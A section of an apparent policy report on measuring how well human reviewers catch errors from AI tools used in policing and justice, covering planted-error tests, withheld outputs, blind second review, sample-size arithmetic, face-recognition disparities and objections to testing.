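A reviewer with limited time should spend most of it on the kinds of cases where the tool is most often wrong. For face searches, an evaluator could group cases by image quality and compare the tool's error rate, the time officers spent checking and the share of errors they caught in each group. Suppose 20% of matches from blurred stills are wrong, against 1% from sharp ones, and officers spend 40 seconds on every match. They are not adjusting their checks to the risk, perhaps because nobody has told them the two error rates.

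The agency could then tell reviewers what it found and see whether they change how they check. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* checked more when it learned that more drafts were defective. Sargeant describes an experiment in which 24 Chinese lawyers reviewed contracts more accurately when a tool showed its confidence and compared clauses with templates. Showing confidence did not improve accuracy in the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, possibly because those participants had no template or similar reference to check against.

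Detection and false override rates also need separate figures for each demographic group. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Police National Database, the false match rate at a threshold of 0.80 was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. If officers rejected 90% of the wrong matches in both groups, the rates would fall to about 1% and 0.01%, and Black women would still face about a hundred times the risk. To bring Black women's rate down to 0.01%, officers would have to reject 99.9% of the wrong matches. Equally careful checking for everyone would reduce the number of people harmed but leave the relative disparity unchanged, despite the Home Office's claim that officers' checks protect the public from bias.

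### Sustainable: the same checking a year later

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI systems that write and test software, pairs conditions for effective review with signs that an organisation meets them. To check whether reviewers have enough time, it suggests comparing how long they take with how long they have, and tracking the queue. If a careful face comparison takes five minutes and an analyst receives 150 matches in a shift of seven and a half hours, she has time to check only 90 of them properly, and more training would not give her time for the other 60.

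Workloads can also change after a successful trial. Sargeant cites research on social care in which managers raised caseload targets in response to time saved by transcription software. A detection rate measured in a quiet pilot is weak evidence of the rate in a busy office, so the agency should repeat the test after any large change in caseload.

The agency should also test the same reviewers over several months. If they catch 80% of test errors in January and 60% in December, and the errors are equally difficult, their checking has got worse. If the agency tested a different group each time, it couldn't distinguish this decline from the effect of staff turnover.

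*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes checking whether reviewers are losing their skills by having them practise regularly without the machine and periodically measuring how many planted faults they catch unaided. Ogbonna and colleagues also want officers to do some tasks without the language model. In a study of 12 UK judges that Sargeant describes, the judges worried about deskilling, most acutely in the lower courts. An agency should measure these skills before it introduces a tool, so that it has a baseline.

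*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't really reviewing. This is true only if the operator has reviewed enough outputs. If a tool is wrong in 0.5% of cases, an analyst has a 61% chance of seeing no errors in 100 outputs, and in that case should override none of them. Over 1,000 outputs, the chance of seeing no errors is below 1%, so a record without overrides becomes suspicious.

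### Designs for a test

| Design | What it measures | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Detection rate | Realistic errors, and somebody to remove them before anyone acts | A planted error reaches a real case |
| Randomly withheld outputs | The tool's effect on decisions and outcomes | Thousands of cases | Some people miss the benefit of a good tool |
| Judgment recorded before the output | How often reviewers abandon a right answer | An extra step in every case | Staff fill it in carelessly |
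| Blind second review | Errors that a reviewer accepted | More qualified staff, and the original material | Both people miss the same errors |
| Retained drafts and logs | What reviewers changed, and when | Storage, and access for outsiders | A log records clicks, not attention |

### Planted errors

Axon's Draft One already offers a crude version of this test. A police department can set the tool to insert silly sentences at random, such as one about a flying squirrel, to check that officers read their drafts (Stanley, 2024, *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*). Axon's chief executive conceded that most agencies say they wouldn't use the setting. Westword's *RoboCop on Patrol* reports that police in Frederick and Wheat Ridge, Colorado, use it, while Arvada and Westminster have turned it off.

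Planting a flying squirrel in a draft report tests only whether the officer read it. An officer who deletes the squirrel may still not have compared the draft with the footage. Real mistakes are less conspicuous. When Arvada police demonstrated the tool to Westword, it changed the name "Martines" to "Martinez" and a vape pen to a "bank pen". The officer caught both. A useful test would include errors like these, along with more damaging ones, such as a threat attributed to the wrong speaker.

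The test should include omissions too. The COPS Office, the US Justice Department's community policing office, describes an AI draft that recorded what an English-speaking victim said but nothing from a person who spoke no English. An officer who reads such a draft without the recording may find nothing odd in it. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. People may be better than software at noticing that something is missing, but a test without omissions would not show whether they are.

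Litvak did not measure false positives, and acknowledges that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. A police test would have to count false overrides, where a reviewer rejects a correct result, and its designers should plant mistakes that the tool has made before. They should also count the cases that reviewers mark as inconclusive, since an analyst can avoid most errors by referring every difficult match to somebody else.

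For a face search, the organisers could submit a still of a volunteer who is not in the database, so that every candidate the system returns is wrong. Those candidates would be real people with custody photographs, so it would be safer to search a separate gallery of volunteers. Either way, one person outside the investigation has to know which cases are tests and stop them before they lead to an arrest or a permanent record.

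Forensic laboratories show that an organisation can test its staff during routine work. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) put blind test samples into its firearms, drugs and toxicology casework, so that analysts did not know whether a case was real. By November 2016 the programme covered five sections, including fingerprints. Analysts normally know when they are taking a proficiency test (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016), but between 2015 and 2018 the Houston analysts recognised only 51 of the 901 test samples they completed. *Solving Daubert’s Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that such a programme can give American courts the data on error rates that many forensic methods lack.

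Airport security tests screeners during their normal work. Software adds a picture of a gun or knife to the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener then learns whether she caught it. In British breast screening, mammogram readers regularly take test sets of cases with known diagnoses, but they know they are being tested.

No police force or court appears to have published how often its reviewers catch realistic errors planted in live work. *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), lists a similar test, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as a way to ensure that reviewers' input is meaningful. But this is one of the "options to consider", whereas keeping an override log and giving reviewers a manageable caseload are among the ways to meet the ICO's expectations.

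### Withheld outputs and first judgments

To test whether the tool and its reviewers produce better results, an agency can withhold the tool's output in a random share of cases, as in Dane County. Planted errors can't test this because they never reach a real decision. The difficulty is getting enough cases. If 28% of released people commit new offences, a trial needs about 6,800 cases, split equally between the two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 25%.

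Some tools, such as face recognition, are harder to switch off for a test, because without a list of candidates officers have no match to review. The agency could instead hide the similarity scores or shuffle the order of the photographs in half of the searches. This would show whether officers rely on the ranking rather than comparing the faces.

Another approach is to record the reviewer's judgment before she sees the tool's output. Suppose a tool gets 100 risk classifications wrong because of errors in the records, and a probation officer working from the file initially gets 60 of those cases right. After seeing the tool's answers, she keeps 45 of her correct answers and changes the other 15 to match the tool's, so her final detection rate is 45%. A colleague who initially got only 45 right and kept all her answers would have the same rate, but she would need better training or fuller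 files rather than protection from the tool's influence. The evaluator needs both the initial and final answers for each case to distinguish these problems.

Writing down a judgment first also changes how people work, as it did in Green and Chen's bail experiment. An agency that uses this step only during a test will therefore measure a procedure it doesn't normally follow.

An officer using a drafting tool has no first answer to record, but he could give his own account before he opens the draft. Stanley similarly recommends that officers dictate what happened and software transcribe it. He is concerned that a draft based on the footage can contaminate an officer's memory. A recording of the officer's account would also let an evaluator see which claims in the signed report came only from the draft.

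### Second reviews, drafts and logs

In a blind second review, a colleague examines the original material without knowing what the first person decided. Houston's firearms section checks some of its work this way. An agency should send outputs that the first reviewer accepted for second review, as well as those the reviewer overrode, because any errors the reviewer missed are among the accepted outputs.

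Comparing the two sets of answers gives an estimate of how many wrong matches both people missed. Suppose an analyst rejects 60 wrong matches, a colleague reviewing the same cases rejects 50, and 40 of these are rejected by both. The colleague caught 40 of the analyst's 60, or two thirds. If she caught two thirds of all the wrong matches, there were 75 in total, and 5 got past both of them. The analyst's detection rate would then be 80%. If lookalikes tend to fool both people, the number they both missed is higher than this estimate.

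Keeping drafts and logs is less work, but the records need to show what officers corrected. Axon says that Draft One records when an officer generated a draft and signed it off, "without storing the draft itself". An auditor could use this to find officers who sign within seconds, but not to see what they changed. Westword reports that prosecutors in King County, Washington, refused AI-written narratives for similar reasons, objecting that the tool doesn't track its own error rate or how many errors officers fix.

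An auditor also needs a list of reports to sample from. The digital rights group EFF asked police agencies for their Draft One reports. The Palm Beach County sheriff's office found more than 3,000 by searching for a disclosure line it requires in each one. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they could not produce a list.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record when each defect in AI-generated work was found. A police force could do the same for case files. If officers find 80 errors during review, prosecutors find another 15 and defence lawyers find 5 more in court, the officers caught at most 80%, because some errors may never have been found.

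### How many errors a test needs

To estimate a detection rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96

wrong outputs. The two 0.5s assume that reviewers catch half of the errors, which is the case that needs the largest sample. An estimate to within 5 points would take four times as many.

If the tool is wrong in 1% of cases, it would take about 9,600 cases to find 96 wrong outputs, and somebody would have to establish the right answer in every case. About 0.5% of the Metropolitan Police's live alerts were wrong in 2024–25, so the force would need about 19,200 alerts. It had 2,077 that year, and at that rate it would need more than nine years.

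Planting 96 errors is much faster, but it makes errors more common than usual. Spread over 9,600 outputs, they would raise a 1% error rate to 2%. Because of the low-prevalence effect, reviewers would probably catch a slightly larger share than usual, so the evaluator should treat the result as optimistic.

An evaluator who wants separate figures for Black and white suspects needs about 96 errors for each group. If three analysts see all 96 errors, the result describes those three better than it describes the force. Showing one error to each of 96 officers gives a result that describes the force but provides almost no information about any one officer.

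When errors are common, checking a sample of real work may be enough. Reviewer A, for example, overrode 800 of 10,000 outputs. An evaluator could re-examine all 800 and a random 1,000 of the 9,200 she accepted, which is 1,800 outputs instead of 10,000. He would expect to find about 33 missed errors among those 1,000 accepted outputs, and could then estimate that she missed between 200 and 400 in total. Her detection rate would then be between 64% and 78%.

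### Outputs with no agreed right answer

The formulas work only when every output is either right or wrong, so they don't suit a summary or a risk score. Expert ratings can help, but they may leave out accuracy. According to the Boulder Police Department, Axon had 24 experts score 120 police narratives without knowing which ones officers had produced with Draft One. The Draft One narratives scored better for terminology and about the same for comprehensiveness, neutrality and objectivity. The experts also scored coherence. None of these five measures requires a comparison with the footage, so a fluent report that named the wrong attacker could have scored well.

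An evaluator could have two experts independently check each summary against the case file, and grade the officer only on errors that both experts identify. If the experts agree on 18 errors and disagree about another 7, the officer's detection rate is the share of those 18 that the officer caught. The 7 disagreements are worth reporting separately because they show how much of the task is a matter of opinion. Participants in the workshop that Ogbonna and colleagues describe agreed that human experts should be the benchmark. The evaluator should therefore have summaries that officers wrote unaided checked in the same way, since those contain mistakes too.

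A risk score may be based on a record that contains definite mistakes. To test whether staff catch them, the organisers could take a closed case, add another person's conviction to the record and recalculate the score. A careful probation officer should notice that the conviction belongs to somebody else. This test doesn't measure whether staff improve on a score calculated from correct data. Researchers need many cases with known outcomes to measure that.

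### Linked tools and the people affected

When one tool passes its output to another, testing each reviewer separately can miss the errors that matter most. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes an end-to-end measure for companies whose AI systems check each other's work. Testers plant flaws throughout the process and count how many both the AI systems and the people miss.

A police force could plant 100 errors in interview transcripts and track them through to the file that prosecutors receive. Suppose the officer who checks the transcripts catches 50, the summarising tool happens to leave out 10, and a sergeant who reads the summaries without the audio catches 4. The other 36 would reach the prosecutor. If the force had instead tested the sergeant alone, using errors that the summarising tool had introduced and giving her the transcript to compare with the summary, she might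 have caught 80% of them.

None of this measures what happens to the people in the files, a gap that Sargeant also found in the UK research. Researchers could compare days in custody, charges that prosecutors later dropped and the time to reach a decision, with and without the tool. They should also ask whether people knew about the tool and had a realistic chance to challenge its output. In experiments with hypothetical tribunal cases, members of the British public thought that even limited assistance from AI made the process less fair and dignified. Sargeant points out that speed also affects how people experience justice, and somebody held in custody might accept an AI summary if it brought his hearing forward by a month. Only research with people who have been through the process can show how they weigh speed against fairness and dignity.

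### Objections to testing

The most serious objection to planted errors is that one could remain in a real case and harm somebody. Houston's programme suggests that careful organisers can manage this risk, but a laboratory controls its samples more tightly than a police force controls its files. A force that can't guarantee it will remove every planted error should use closed cases and accept that officers may guess they are being tested. Ogbonna and colleagues suggest starting live tests with less sensitive crimes such as shoplifting. Their participants also wanted police to ask people for consent to a tool handling their data, but a distressed victim may not be able to consent freely, and anyone can withdraw consent. Police may therefore need another legal basis for using the data.

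Staff may feel that their employer is trying to trap them. The agency can tell them that tests take place without saying when, and promise not to use the results for discipline. It gives up little by promising this, because one or two planted errors per officer can't show who is careless. Knowing about the tests may make everybody more careful. That helps during testing, but the agency can't assume that the detection rate will stay the same afterward.

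Staff time is a weaker objection for large agencies than for small ones. If each planted error takes three hours to prepare, track and remove, a test with 96 errors would take 288 hours, or less than eight weeks of one person's time. If the 43 forces in England and Wales shared one test of the same tool, each would need to plant only two or three errors. Ogbonna and colleagues want PoliceAI, the national centre, to help forces evaluate tools together and share test data. The Ministry of Justice has named small samples, poor access to data and limited central oversight among its own barriers to evaluation, and a shared programme would ease all three. Agencies don't need to test everything this thoroughly. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), advises matching the rigour of oversight to the risk, so face matches and witness statements would need much more rigorous oversight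 than meeting notes.

Agencies and vendors may prefer to keep the results secret. An Axon executive said the company doesn't store drafts partly to avoid "disclosure headaches" for its customers, and publishing a detection rate could cause similar problems. If officers miss 40% of false statements in drafts, every defence lawyer with an AI-written report in the case will want to say so, which is a good reason for the defence to have the figure. A force can publish its detection rate, false override rate, sample size and dates without revealing which images it used or whom it is looking for.

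Secrecy is also a reason to let outsiders run the test. A workshop participant worried that evaluators might sabotage a tool to protect their jobs, while managers who bought the tool have an incentive to make it look good. Ogbonna and colleagues suggest that independent researchers design the evaluation and police supply the sensitive data. In *The Future of Justice*, Duke's Wilson Center offers independent evaluations to criminal justice agencies and describes its studies of ShotSpotter for two cities in North Carolina. Its listed questions cover whether a tool works, meets the agency's needs and treats people fairly, so an agency would have to ask the center to test the human reviewers as well.

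Judges need a different kind of test. Nobody should add a fake conviction to the file of a real defendant awaiting sentencing, and a government that graded individual judges on their overrides could use the grades to pressure them. The judiciary could instead run its own tests, using invented files in training sessions, and publish only the combined results. It should grade judges on whether they catch factual errors, such as a score based on another man's record, and not on whether they follow the score, because a judge can read an accurate score and still decide that a 19-year-old deserves leniency without having missed anything.
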